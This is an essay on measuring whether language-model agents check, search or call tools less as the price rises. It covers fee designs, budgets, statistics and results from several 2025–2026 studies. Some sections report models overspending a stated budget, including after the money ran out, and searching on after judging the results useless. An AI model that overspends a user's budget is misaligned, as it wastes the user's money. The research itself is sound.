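Real agents may not follow any of these policies strictly. Suppose an agent always makes one check out of habit and weighs the price of any further ones. It makes three checks at $0.02, two at $0.20, one at $2 and one at $10. A pure weigher differs only at $10, where it makes none, so an experimenter who stopped at $2 would miss the habit. The useless check would also reveal the habit, because the agent would still make one.

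Averages can also hide a mixture of habit and weighing. If an agent habitually makes two checks in half of its tasks and weighs costs in the rest, its averages at the four prices are 2.5, 2, 1.5 and 1. This looks like a weigher with a mild response to price. But at $10, where the average is one check, the agent makes either two checks or none in each task. The experimenter should look at the counts for each task before averaging them.

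The policy may also depend on how a task is presented. *AllocBench* (Wang and Xu, 2026) studied how language models decide which tools to build, which, like checking, involves spending limited resources on an uncertain benefit. A model saw 60 items of various kinds, one at a time, and could claim only three kinds, so it did best to wait until a kind had come up again before claiming it. When the items were coloured balls, Claude Opus 4.8 made only 4% of its claims the first time it saw a kind. When they were maths problems and each claim required it to write code, that figure was 92%, even though the score didn't depend on whether the code worked. In a version with a stated cost for each claim, choices responded to changes in the cost in the ball game but not when claims required code. A flat curve in a coding task therefore doesn't prove that an agent ignores prices elsewhere.

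Even an agent that weighs costs may not make the same choice every time. One simple model of this makes the probability of a check depend on how far its value, v, exceeds its price, c:

probability of checking = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(v − c)))

Here k measures how consistent the agent is. For the first check in the $50 example, where v is $4.50, an agent with a k of 1 per dollar checks 92% of the time at $2, 50% at $4.50 and 8% at $7. The sharp step becomes a slope, with its midpoint still at the break-even price. An agent that checks half the time out of erratic habit does so at every price, with no slope.

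Inconsistent agents create a further problem when their behaviour changes during a task. An agent that becomes more likely to stop as time passes can look as if it is responding to a run of useless results, because the run also gets longer with time. Zhang and colleagues tested their measures for this problem on simulated agents. Their first measure compared how often an agent stopped after four or five failed searches with how often it stopped after one or two. An agent programmed to stop at the sixth action scored +0.50, higher than the +0.44 of an agent programmed to stop after judging five results in a row useless. Their second measure compared agents at the same step, after an unbroken run of useless results and after a history that included a useful one. On this measure, the agent that stopped at the sixth action scored zero and the one that stopped after five useless results scored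 +0.38. The second measure also distinguished between agents that became gradually more likely to stop, which scored zero if the likelihood depended on time and +0.31 if it depended on the useless results.

Experiments on price should also compare decisions at the same step under different prices. If the price rises during a task, an agent that checks less as the task goes on will seem to be responding to the price. The task must last long enough for the agent's rule to take effect. With eight actions, neither of Zhang and colleagues' measures could detect a simulated agent that stopped after seven useless results, because the task ended before it had that many.

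## How can the price be changed while everything else stays the same?

An experimenter can raise the price of checking by deducting points, shrinking the reward, charging for tokens, making the agent wait or capping its spending. Most of these methods also change something else, such as the agent's remaining budget or the length of its transcript. If the agent then checks less, that other change may be the reason.

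The cleanest way to charge for checking is to subtract a fixed fee per check from the final score. The proof that checking can't rise with its price applies to this charge as long as the score can go below zero. If the experimenter counts negative scores as zero, an agent whose fees already exceed the value of a right answer can keep checking without lowering its score.

### What else each charge changes

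With a discount, each check reduces the final reward by a percentage, so it takes away more expected points when the agent is more likely to succeed. Suppose a right answer earns 100 points and each check takes 5% off. The agent shouldn't make a check that raises its chance of success from 90% to 94%, because 95% of 94 points is 89.3, less than the 90 it could expect without checking. But it should make one that raises the chance from 20% to 24%, because 95% of 24 is 22.8, more than 20. With a flat fee of 3 points per check instead, the agent should make both, since each adds 4 expected points before the fee.

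A discount also makes doubling the stakes useless as a test. Doubling the reward doubles both the price and the value of a check, so even an agent that weighs the two perfectly won't change its behaviour. The experimenter could set a separate discount for each task so that every check costs the same number of points, but a fee does this without anyone needing to know the chances of success.

If the agent pays fees out of a fixed budget, a higher fee also makes it poorer. Suppose it starts with 100 points, makes ten checks at 2 points each and keeps 80 for later tasks. At 8 points each, the same ten checks would leave it with 20. It might check less to save points for later, even if it thinks each check is worth 8 points. To prevent this, the experimenter can add 60 points to the budget when the fee goes up, so that ten checks again leave 80. Economists call this Slutsky compensation. Skipping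 a check still saves the agent 8 points rather than 2. The experimenter must set the extra amount in advance, because refunding each fee as the agent pays it would make checking free.

A hard budget acts as a price only when it stops an agent from making checks it wants. In the $50 example, a cap of eight checks has no effect on an agent that wants three, but a cap of two has the same effect as a price between 5 and 49 cents. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gave each tool a random price between 5 and 50 and each task a budget of 50, and an agent that overspent earned nothing. Telling GPT-4.1 mini the prices and its spending so far cut its average spending from 102.1 to 43.4, though it still overspent on 32.8% of tasks. Agents gained nothing from unspent money, so the drop doesn't show that the model found the calls it dropped too expensive.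 To isolate the effect of price, an experimenter who doubles prices should also double the budget.

Tokens are a natural price because companies charge for them, but the price of a check in tokens depends on when the agent runs it. An agent's software typically sends the model the whole transcript again at every step. If a test prints 2,000 tokens of output and the agent takes 30 more steps, the model reads 60,000 extra tokens. With only two steps left, it reads 4,000, so the same check gets cheaper as the task goes on. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed eight models on 500 coding problems and found that this rereading dominated the bill, even though providers charge a reduced rate for it. An agent also can't weigh a price that it doesn't know. When the study asked the models to predict their token use before starting, their predictions were systematically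 too low and correlated only weakly or moderately with actual use (0.39 at best).

Another drawback of raising a check's price by lengthening its output is that a longer transcript may itself change how a model behaves. To avoid this, the experimenter can pad the output to the same length in every condition and charge the agent for the padding in only some of them.

Making the agent wait for each check has similar problems. A language model generates nothing while it waits, so a delay can affect its choices only if the transcript records it, for instance through time stamps. If the agent has a one-hour deadline, it can run at most six ten-minute checks, so the delay also caps the number of checks. The experimenter should stop the deadline clock while a check runs and deduct a fixed number of points for each minute of waiting.

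### A protocol

Suppose a right answer earns 100 points, and running a test before submitting raises the chance of success from 80% to 92% on average. The test then adds 12 points to the expected score, so the break-even price is 12 points.

1. State the scoring rules, including the value of a right answer, and change only the number that gives the price. Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025), in *Cash or Comfort?*, asked six models how much money would justify making a user wait an extra hour. When they rewrote the request in the first person, GPT-4o's answer fell from €5.32 to €2.49 and Gemini 2.0 Flash's rose from €0.20 to €1.19. It is therefore worth repeating the experiment in several wordings.

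2. Estimate what the check adds on each task. Wu and colleagues ran each task without the tool, with the tool compulsory, and with the choice left to the model. For checks, the experimenter can save the transcript when the agent has a finished draft and continue it in three copies under those three rules. The first two copies give the value of the check and the third shows the agent's decision. This takes many drafts. If the check repairs 12% of drafts and spoils none, an estimate from 20 drafts has a standard error of about 7 points, more than half the gain itself. Pooling 500 drafts of similar tasks reduces it to about 1.5 points.

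3. Choose prices on both sides of break-even, such as 3, 5, 9, 16, 28 and 49 points, each about 1.75 times the last. Round numbers are risky. Cedro and colleagues found that some models suddenly tended to refuse offers of exactly €10, €100 or €1,000.

4. Add the three control conditions in the table below. A price of zero isn't enough by itself, because models can treat it strangely. Most of those that Cedro and colleagues tested tended to reject or undervalue money offered for no inconvenience at all, and when asked why, they often called the offer suspicious.

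5. Use every task at every price, in a fresh session each time, and randomize the order. If the price changes within a session, let it rise in half the sessions and fall in the other half.

6. Preregister the study, which means publishing the prices, the definition of a check, the number of runs and the main analysis before collecting data. Otherwise it is tempting to pick whichever definition of a check gives the clearest curve.

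| Condition | What the agent reads about the price | Should a weigher check? |
|---|---|---|
| No mention | Nothing | Yes |
| Cost mentioned, not charged | "Tests cost 28 points in some versions of this task, but nothing in this one." | Yes |
| Zero price | "Each test costs 0 points." | Yes |
| Low price | "Each test costs 3 points." (or 5 or 9) | Yes |
| High price | "Each test costs 16 points." (or 28 or 49) | No |

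Suppose the prompt mentions a cost of 28 points but the agent doesn't have to pay it. If the agent checks as little as it does when it has to pay the 28 points, the wording caused the drop in checking.

### What counts as a check

An agent may reread a file to find out whether its edit is right or to plan the next edit, and only the first is checking. Published categories don't always separate the two. Bai and colleagues divided Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs into phases and classed 16.59% of the steps as validation. But their closing phase also includes final checks, and the validation phase may include test runs that the agent uses to decide what to fix next. A workable rule for an experiment is to count an action as a check if the agent already has a complete answer it could submit and the action examines that answer without changing it.

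The experimenter also has to define what counts as one check. If the fee applies to each command, an agent can put five tests into one command and pay once. It then runs fewer commands but checks as much as before. Charging for each test prevents this.

Rechecking inside the model's reasoning is harder to deal with. Many models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, where they may redo a calculation or reread their own code. This is also checking, but a fee on test runs doesn't apply to it. If the agent reasons for longer instead of running tests, counting only test runs will overestimate how much checking has fallen. Providers often hide the reasoning text but still report how many tokens it used. The experimenter can record those tokens at each price, report them separately from test runs, and repeat the experiment with a fixed limit on reasoning.

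### Estimating the response

When each task offers one check, the natural way to show the results is to plot the share of tasks on which the agent checks against the logarithm of the price. A common choice of curve is:

share checked = 1 / (1 + (c / c*)^b)

Here c is the price, c* is the price at which the agent checks half the time, and b sets how steeply checking falls as the price rises. With c* at 12 points and b at 2, the agent checks 94% of the time at 3 points, 64% at 9, 36% at 16 and 6% at 49. The elasticity of checking is −b times the share of tasks left unchecked, so it goes from about −0.1 at 3 points to −1.9 at 49. The experimenter can compare c* with the break-even price measured in step 2. Cedro and colleagues estimated their models' prices in much the same way. They tried 100 amounts from €0.10 to €1,000, found the amount at which acceptance was 50%, and refitted the curve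 to 2,000 random resamples of the data to estimate the uncertainty.

Zero has no logarithm, so a price of zero needs a separate comparison, and a count of zero checks causes trouble for measures such as a regression that uses the logarithm of the count. The usual solution for zero counts is the arc elasticity, which divides each change by the average of the old and new values rather than by the old value. If checking falls from four to none as the price rises from 1 point to 3, the quantity changes by −4/2, or −200%, and the price by 2/2, or 100%, so the arc elasticity is −2. It would also be −2 if checking fell from forty to none, so the raw counts should be reported with it. The arc elasticity doesn't help with a starting price of zero, because the price change is then 200% whether the new price is one point or fifty.

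A statistical model fitted to individual decisions can use the measured value of each check, v, as well as its price:

log-odds of checking = a + βv − γc

For an agent that weighs costs, β and γ should be equal, because a point paid in fees matters as much as a point gained from a right answer. If γ is half of β, the agent gives fees half the weight it should. A large positive a means the agent tends to check even when the check is worth no more than its price. However, errors in measuring v usually push the estimate of β towards zero, which makes the agent look more sensitive to fees than it is.

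To work out how many runs the experiment needs, suppose a higher price should reduce the share of tasks checked from 60% to 50%. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, the number of runs at each price is:

7.85 × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.1² ≈ 385

Detecting a fall from 60% to 55% takes about 1,530 runs at each price. This calculation assumes independent runs, but runs of the same task resemble each other. If the experimenter uses different tasks at each price, runs each task five times, and the correlation between runs of one task is 0.3, the experiment needs 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2 times as many runs. A requirement of 385 runs at each price, for example, would become 847 runs, or 170 tasks. Using the same tasks at both prices avoids much of this increase because differences between tasks cancel.

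If 385 independent runs at each price showed no difference, the 95% confidence interval would still extend about 7 percentage points either way, so ruling out a smaller fall requires more runs.

### Is a stated price real to a model that owns no money?

Nothing happens to a language model when a prompt deducts 9 points for checking. If the model checks just as often when the fee rises, the fee might never have given it a reason to check less.

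Experiments with promised payments give some reason to worry. *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) describes an early experiment in which prompts offered tips of $1, $10, $100 or $1,000 for a perfect answer, or said there would be no tip. In *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) found that tips and threats had no meaningful effect on difficult benchmarks overall, although answers to individual questions varied unpredictably.

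*Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger, preregistered test of 23 models on eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as counting zeros in a grid. Accuracy was 68.1% when the prompt said there was no payment, 68.6% when it promised $0.50 per correct answer, and 68.5% when it didn't mention money. With 3,680 answers in each condition, the test would probably have detected a difference of 3 percentage points. But all the models got the addition problems right without payment, and a cap of 2,048 tokens per answer left them little room to work harder. *Artificial Effort* suggests that the models were always exerting maximum effort, in which case payment could not have increased it.

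Dollars may be the wrong reward. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, looked for rewards that models do prefer. They had seven models choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries. From these choices they built a ranking for each model, which predicted 94% of its other choices. They then told the models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their essay, translation or other piece of writing won a competition. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for a high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the prompt instead urged the model to do its best, the judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time, so the models were capable of better work.

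All of these experiments measured the quality of work, but running a test is a choice between actions, and rewards may affect choices more than quality. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) promised five older models $1,000 for completing a task. The models reported higher motivation and became substantially more likely to pick that task over another. Encouragements had mixed effects on how well the models did the work. So a fee could change how often a model checks even if a bonus wouldn't make it check more carefully.

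Models also respond to money when it belongs to someone else. In most of the scenarios that Cedro and colleagues tried, there was a fairly sharp amount above which a model accepted an inconvenience on the user's behalf. But these amounts differed enormously. Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted an hour's wait for €0.20, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet required €11.09, about 55 times as much. If the price of a check is an hour of the user's time, two models that weigh costs equally well could check at very different rates because they value that hour differently. An experimenter who charges in waiting time should measure each model's valuation first. (These were also hypothetical yes-or-no questions, which may not predict what an agent does in the middle of a long task.)

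If the fee is in points, the model only needs to follow the task's scoring rule. The experimenter can test whether it does by offering two identical checks at different prices. An agent that picks between them at random is ignoring the price, so its flat curve can't show how it weighs costs. The flat curve is much more informative about this if the agent reliably picks the cheaper check but checks just as often when only the expensive one is available. Adding a condition that directly tells the agent to check only when necessary, as Zhou and Ackerman did with effort, also helps confirm that its rate of checking can change at all.

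Developers can also build a price into training by subtracting a penalty from the reward each time the model calls a tool. This price has real consequences because it shapes what the model learns to do. But it's a poor way to measure a demand curve, because each price requires a separately trained model, and training may change the model's skill and its estimates of its own errors as well as its willingness to check. Liu and colleagues add that tool prices and quality change after training, so what a model has learned about them goes out of date. A model trained with a penalty of 5 points per check may keep checking at the rate that suited that penalty even when the prompt states a price of 1 or 20. Its demand curve for stated prices would then be flat, even though a price had shaped its behaviour. Developers could avoid this by stating the penalty in the prompt and varying it during training,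 which would reward the model for adjusting to the stated price.

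## Do language models call a tool less often when each call costs more?

Several language models use a tool less when its price goes up. But researchers have mostly asked them to stay within a budget rather than judge whether each call is worth its price. In one direct test, Wu and colleagues raised the stated price of a web search from $0 to $10,000. Most of the models searched less as the price rose, yet they regularly spent more than they had.

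The models decided whether to search before they wrote an answer, so they searched to gather facts rather than to check finished work. The decision is similar, though, because in both cases the model pays for information that may not improve the result.

### What a search was worth

For the main experiment, Wu and colleagues took 500 names of people, places, products and other things from real ChatGPT conversations. A model had to write a paragraph about each one. GPT-4o then split the paragraph into claims and looked them up online, and the score was the share of claims it judged correct. Three people reviewed GPT-4o's verdicts on 100 responses, but two of them agreed with nearly all the verdicts, so this was only a limited check on the scoring.

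In the study's terms, a model had a "true need" for the search if its unaided score was below 0.9, and the search's "true utility" was the change in score when the model had to search. GPT-OSS-120B needed help with 350 of the 500 names, but searching moved its paragraphs on only 154 of those into a higher band of scores. So even when a model can't answer well alone, the decision to search should depend on whether the search is likely to help. Searching also made some paragraphs worse. For "Sky Blue", the model described a colour without a search and scored 1, but after searching it wrote mainly about Coventry City, an English football club with that nickname, and scored 0.58.

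### What happened when the price rose

In the price runs, each prompt included the cost of a search, a total budget of $10,000, and a running count of the questions answered and the searches made. One version also included the number of searches the model could still afford, while in the other the model had to work this out. For example, at $50 a search, a model that had made 80 searches had spent $4,000 and could afford 120 more. Wu and colleagues also counted the searches models made after the money ran out, to see how they behaved when the budget wasn't enforced.

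When the prompt included the number of searches remaining, Qwen3-30B-A3B kept closest to its budget, followed by GPT-OSS-120B. Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral Small 3.1 responded only weakly to the price. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-30B-IT often overspent, even at prices above $50. When the prompt left out this number, every model failed to control its spending.

That failure probably happened because the models didn't work out how many searches they had left unless something prompted them to. Difficulty with arithmetic is a less likely explanation, at least for the stronger models. The calculation takes one subtraction and one division, and in another part of the study GPT-OSS-120B solved 90% of a set of long multiplication problems without a calculator.

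Wu and colleagues name only the six open models in their price results. These models have between 3 billion and 120 billion parameters and came out in 2024 or 2025, so the leading models of 2026 may behave differently. Wu and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5, a more capable model, but they describe its behaviour only when no price was stated. GPT-5.5 searched for 32% of the names and scored 0.85, the same as when it never searched. It would have scored 0.94 with perfect choices about when to search, so even GPT-5.5 was poor at judging which searches would help.

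### Keeping to a budget is not weighing a price

A $10,000 budget covers searches for all 500 names at up to $20 each, so it limits a model's searches only above that price. If a model would search for fewer names anyway, the limit takes effect at a higher price. GPT-OSS-120B made 152 searches when no price was mentioned. At $50 each, these would cost $7,600, so it could have stayed within its budget without responding to the price at all. Gemma searched for 92% of the names, which would cost $23,000 at the same price. Part of the difference between the two models' records may therefore come from how much they searched to begin with.

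The table shows what two agents that never exceed their budgets would do. Each makes as many searches as it would if searches were free, unless its budget can't cover that many.

| Price per search | Searches the budget allows | Model that wants 152 | Model that wants 460 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 1,000 | 152 | 460 |
| $20 | 500 | 152 | 460 |
| $50 | 200 | 152 | 200 |
| $100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
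| $1,000 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| $10,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Once the budget limits how many searches the model can make, the number of searches is $10,000 divided by the price. Doubling the price halves the searches, and the elasticity is −1 for small changes in price. This holds whether the searches are very valuable or nearly worthless, so we can't infer how much the model values them from the slope of the curve.

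The number of searches models made without a stated price is also uncertain. Mistral made none according to one of the paper's tables and 172 according to another. This makes it hard to say how far a model's searching fell.

A bigger problem is that the prompt doesn't give a dollar value for a correct answer. Searching raised Gemma's average score from 0.60 to 0.80, so an average search is worth $20 to Gemma's user if a fully accurate paragraph is worth $100. A price of $50 would then be too high, but it would be a bargain if the paragraph were worth $10,000 and the search $2,000. The prompt also gives no use for leftover money, so a search has no break-even price, and an agent whose only goal is accuracy should make every helpful search it can afford.

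The experiment needs two changes to test whether a model weighs the value of information against its price. First, the prompt should state what accuracy is worth and deduct the cost of searching from it. If a fully accurate paragraph earns $200, a search expected to raise the score by 0.3 is worth $60, so the model should make it at $50 and skip it at $100. Second, the budget should always cover 500 searches, which means $25,000 at a price of $50 and $50,000 at $100, and any money left over should count towards the final result. A model that only keeps to its budget would then search equally often at both prices, while one that weighs value against price would search less at $100.

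### Did the models choose the right searches?

A model can stay within its budget and still choose its searches poorly. Wu and colleagues compared the searches each model made under a budget with those that would have improved its scores most, and found little agreement. When the budget allowed very few searches, GPT-OSS-120B, Llama and Mistral sometimes picked the most useful one, but their choices matched the best searches much less closely as the budget grew.

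This comparison is harsh because the models saw the names one at a time, so a model with ten searches left couldn't know whether later names would need them more. A fairer standard is whether the model chose better than chance. Wu and colleagues give the figures for this in a separate test, which used the choices each model made when no price was stated and counted only its first 100 searches. If those 100 searches had gone to names picked at random, the expected score would be the score without searching plus a fifth of the gain from always searching.

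| Model | Never searches | Always searches | 100 random searches | First 100 of its own searches | 100 searches chosen by predicted need |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-30B-IT | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.70 (made none) | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
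| Gemma 3 27B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

GPT-OSS-120B gained more than twice as much from its searches as it would have from random ones. Qwen3-30B-A3B also did better than chance. Gemma, Llama and Qwen3-30B-IT did about as well as chance. This isn't surprising, because they searched for at least 92% of the names, so their first 100 searches covered nearly the same names as the first 100 on the list.

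For the last column, Wu and colleagues trained a small classifier that used a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a question, to predict whether the model needed help. Using the classifier to decide when to search beat every model's own choices except GPT-OSS-120B's, though only by 0.01 to 0.03. Predicting whether a search would help was harder, since that also depends on what the search returns and how well the model uses it.

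### Paying points to uncover information

Unlike the web search experiment, an experiment from MIT gives the reward a stated value, in the same points as the price of information. Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026), in *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, gave 14 models a game that other researchers had designed for people. The game uses a table with a row for each prize and a column for each basket. Each cell contains the number of that prize in that basket, and all the cells start hidden. The player can spend points to uncover cells, then picks a basket and earns the value of its prizes, minus the points spent.

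An earlier version of the paper, *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025), reports that uncovering a cell cost 2 points in most of the games. The numbers in the cells ran from 0 to 10, and the values of the prizes always added up to 30.

This makes it possible to estimate what uncovering a cell is worth. Suppose each number from 0 to 10 is equally likely and the player has uncovered nothing yet. If the cell shows more than the average of 5, the player has a reason to pick that basket, and if it shows less, a reason to pick another. Choosing this way raises the expected number of that prize in the chosen basket by about 1.4. If the prize is worth 17 points, uncovering the cell gains the player about 23 points on average, far more than the price of 2. If the prize is worth 1 point, the gain is only about 1.4 points, so the player should leave the cell hidden.

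The next table gives average earnings after costs in the ordinary version of one set of games.

| Player | Points after costs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 143 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 146 |
| Picking a basket at random | 150 |
| People | 161 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 164 |
| GPT-5 | 167 |
| Best possible play | 184 |

GPT-4o Mini often uncovered entire rows or columns and earned less than picking a basket blindly would earn on average. GPT-3.5 Turbo uncovered almost nothing. The two models earned nearly the same, so their earnings alone wouldn't show that one uncovered far too much and the other far too little. GPT-5 did better than people, but its gain over a random choice was only about half that of perfect play.

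GPT-4o Mini may have ignored the price or overestimated how much each cell would help. One set of games did vary the price. Cells normally cost 3 points, but in half of these games the cells for one randomly chosen prize cost only 1. The researchers treated the discount as a nudge, a change in how options are presented that steers people without taking any option away.

People uncovered a cell in the cheap row first 94% of the time when the discount was on the most valuable prize, but only 57% of the time when it was on a less valuable one. In the second case, Gemini 1.5 Pro started with the cheap row in every game, GPT-5 Mini in 95% of games and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 86%. Under the same assumptions as before, the 2-point saving makes up for the less useful information only if the two prizes differ by about a point. These three models evidently responded to the low price but gave too little weight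 to how useful the information was. GPT-5, o3 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet behaved much like people.

The discount also marked one row as different, and many of the models readily follow such cues. When the game offered one basket as a default, people took it 88% of the time and GPT-4o took it every time. Another version of the game could mark a row without discounting it, to separate the effect of the price from that of the mark.

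Cherep and colleagues measured which cell the models uncovered first. This shows what a model prefers when two prices are on offer, but not how many cells it would buy if all of them became more expensive. Their game would be well suited to measuring that. An experimenter could use identical tables at prices from half a point to 50 points and compare each model's purchases with the best possible play.

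Models can be very sensitive to prices in other settings. When the MIT Media Lab tested 17 models as online shoppers in more than 80,000 experiments, product prices strongly influenced the models' choices, and the models treated a user's tight budget almost as a hard rule. However, a shopper can read each product's price and features on the page, while an agent that buys information has to estimate how much the information will help.

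### Priced tools and hard caps

Models also cut back when they have to pay for several tools out of one small budget. GPT-4.1 mini did so when Liu and colleagues told it the prices, and GPT-5 nano cut its spending even more. Dividing each model's average spending by the average price per call gives a rough estimate of how many calls it made.

| Model | Prices in the prompt? | Average spending | Average price per call | Approximate calls |
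|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | No | 102.1 | 28.2 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Yes | 43.4 | 24.2 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5 nano | No | 145.8 | 27.8 | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 nano | Yes | 38.1 | 20.1 | 1.9 |

When the models couldn't see the prices, they paid about as much per tool as they would have by choosing at random, which averages 27.5. When they could see them, they made far fewer calls and chose somewhat cheaper tools. GPT-5 nano still went over its budget on 12.4% of tasks, a much smaller share than GPT-4.1 mini. Both models clearly used the price information, but having a budget was enough reason to do so.

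Liu and colleagues also changed the prices of the most relevant tools by up to 50% in either direction. This is closer to a test of price, and it noticeably affected how many tasks the models solved. However, the paper reports success rates at each price, not numbers of calls, so it doesn't show whether the models called a tool less often when its price rose.

Some studies limit the number of calls without charging the agent for them. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro difficult questions that required web searches. With a limit of 10 searches per question it made 7.9 on average, and with a limit of 30 it made 13.8. Raising the limit to 100 increased this only to 14.2, because the model usually stopped when it thought it had found the answer or was stuck. The researchers calculated the cost of each run afterwards,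 and the agent had no reason to save money.

They then added a message after each tool call with the number of calls used and remaining. With the limit set at 10, the average number of searches rose from 7.9 to 8.5, the model opened almost twice as many web pages, and accuracy rose from 10.3% to 12.8%. The count alone may not have caused the change, because the message also included an instruction to make the best use of resources, and the opening prompt included advice on how to search with different amounts of budget left. Still, telling an agent how much budget remains can encourage it to make more calls, so stating a high price next to a large remaining budget may discourage and encourage calls at the same time.

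## When agents keep searching, do they respond to evidence, price or deadline?

An agent can make fewer calls under a tight budget while ignoring what those calls return. To find out what makes it stop, an experimenter needs to know at every step whether another search could help, which they can't tell with a real search engine. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang and colleagues solved this problem by deliberately breaking a search tool. Language models nearly always judged the broken tool's results useless, yet most kept using it.

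### A search tool that fails on schedule

Each question required two facts from different articles. For example, to say where a film's director was born, an agent first had to find out who directed the film. Every question came with a library of ten paragraphs, two of which contained the facts. The agent could search the library, look up a word in an article or submit an answer. If it hadn't answered within eight actions, the question counted as wrong.

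When the tool failed, it returned a paragraph from another question's library. The task had six versions. The tool always worked in one and always failed in another. In three versions, it failed for the first one, two or three results and then recovered. In the last, it worked twice and then failed permanently. An agent that gave up at the first bad result would therefore do badly in some versions, and so would one that never gave up.

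Zhang and colleagues recorded the agents' judgments, beliefs and actions separately. They asked the agents whether each result was useful, and had three of the models estimate their chances of being right if they kept searching and if they answered immediately. They asked these questions in copies of the conversation that they then discarded. They also replayed runs up to a given point and made the model answer there, to measure how often it would have been right.

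### Comparing decisions at the same step

An agent that responds to evidence should become more willing to answer as it gets more useless results in a row. Because this run of useless results also grows with time, the time-matched contrast compares decisions made at the same step.

Suppose an agent has seen five results and is about to take its sixth action. In history A, it judged all five useless. In history B, it judged the second useful and the rest useless. The agent has used the same number of actions in both histories and has the same number left, but its current run of useless results is five in A and three in B. The contrast is the share of decisions in which the agent answers after history A, minus the share after history B. The table shows some imaginary agents.

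| Agent | Answers after A | Answers after B | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after five useless results in a row | 100% | 0% | +1 |
| Always answers at its sixth action | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Always answers at its last action | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Answers 30% of the time at this step | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Sometimes answers if it has found something useful | 0% | 40% | −0.4 |

An agent that stops after a fixed number of actions scores zero because both histories are at the sixth action. An agent that waits for the deadline also scores zero because the deadline is two actions away in both.

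The full measure pools decisions made after three, four, five and six results, and leaves out the final action because it is the last chance to answer. Pooling lowers the score of the first agent in the table, which scores +1 after five results but zero after three or four, and never reaches a sixth useless result. If each of those three steps has the same number of decisions, the agent's pooled contrast is +0.33.

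### The models knew, but kept searching

With a failing tool, every model whose judgments Zhang and colleagues recorded called the results useless 97–100% of the time. But the first time they retrieved a paragraph with one of the necessary facts, most of the models called it useful in 77–98% of cases, though Qwen2.5-7B did so in only 57%. The open models' written reasoning agreed with their replies 87–96% of the time, so the judgments weren't just a product of being asked.

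The next table shows what six of the seven models did when the tool always failed and they had judged five results in a row useless. The number in a Qwen or Llama model's name gives its size in billions of parameters. Search-R1 is a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to use a search engine.

| Model | Questions with five useless judgments in a row | Questions it then answered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 122 | 3 |
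| Llama-3.1-8B | 282 | 1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 292 | 1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 284 | 19 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 284 | 1 |
| Search-R1 | 165 | 29 |

Five of the seven models answered at most 7% of these questions, and on the rest they nearly always searched until they ran out of actions. They often could have answered correctly. When forced to answer after the fifth useless result, Claude Haiku 4.5 was right on 114 of its 284 questions (40%).

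The time-matched contrast was between −0.11 and −0.02 for all four Qwen and Llama models in the table. A negative score could mean that a model tends to answer after finding something useful, so Zhang and colleagues also estimated the effect of each further useless result separately. Each one lowered the three smallest models' chance of answering by one or two percentage points, when it should have raised that chance. The contrasts were negative again on 300 new questions, for which the researchers had written down their predictions in advance.

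### Making the agent stop

Zhang and colleagues then changed the software that runs the agent so that, after five useless judgments in a row, the agent could only submit an answer. This rule produced contrasts of +0.33 to +0.40, which was expected because it forced the agent to stop. It also raised average success over the six versions by 2.6 to 9.7 percentage points for the four open models and Haiku. In a control, the software replaced each model's judgments with random ones that were "useless" equally often overall. The three smallest models did 1.1 to 2.9 points worse with random judgments than with their own. Five "useless" judgments in a row are less common when judgments are random, so the rule applied less often when the tool was failing.

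Telling the models to follow the same rule worked much less well. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B followed it only in part, with contrasts of +0.09 and +0.08. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B often answered early regardless of their judgments. Showing the three smallest models a running count of their useless judgments didn't make them base their stopping on that count either.

### A later deadline and more searching

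The original prompt didn't mention the limit of eight actions. Another version stated the limit, counted down the remaining actions, warned that an unanswered question would be scored as wrong, and allowed the agent to answer from memory. With this version, the three small models answered far more often overall, but when the tool always failed, they gave 51–79% of their answers at the last action.

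Doubling the limit to sixteen actions showed what these answers depended on. The table gives results for the tool that always failed and states the action limit.

| Model | Median action at which it answered (8 allowed → 16 allowed) | Calls per question | Questions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 → 16 | 6.8 → 13.4 | 9.0% → 9.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 → 16 | 7.0 → 14.4 | 5.7% → 5.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 → 16 | 5.8 → 12.0 | 20.3% → 18.3% |
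| Qwen3-32B | 6 → 7 | 4.6 → 6.7 | 33.0% → 34.7% |

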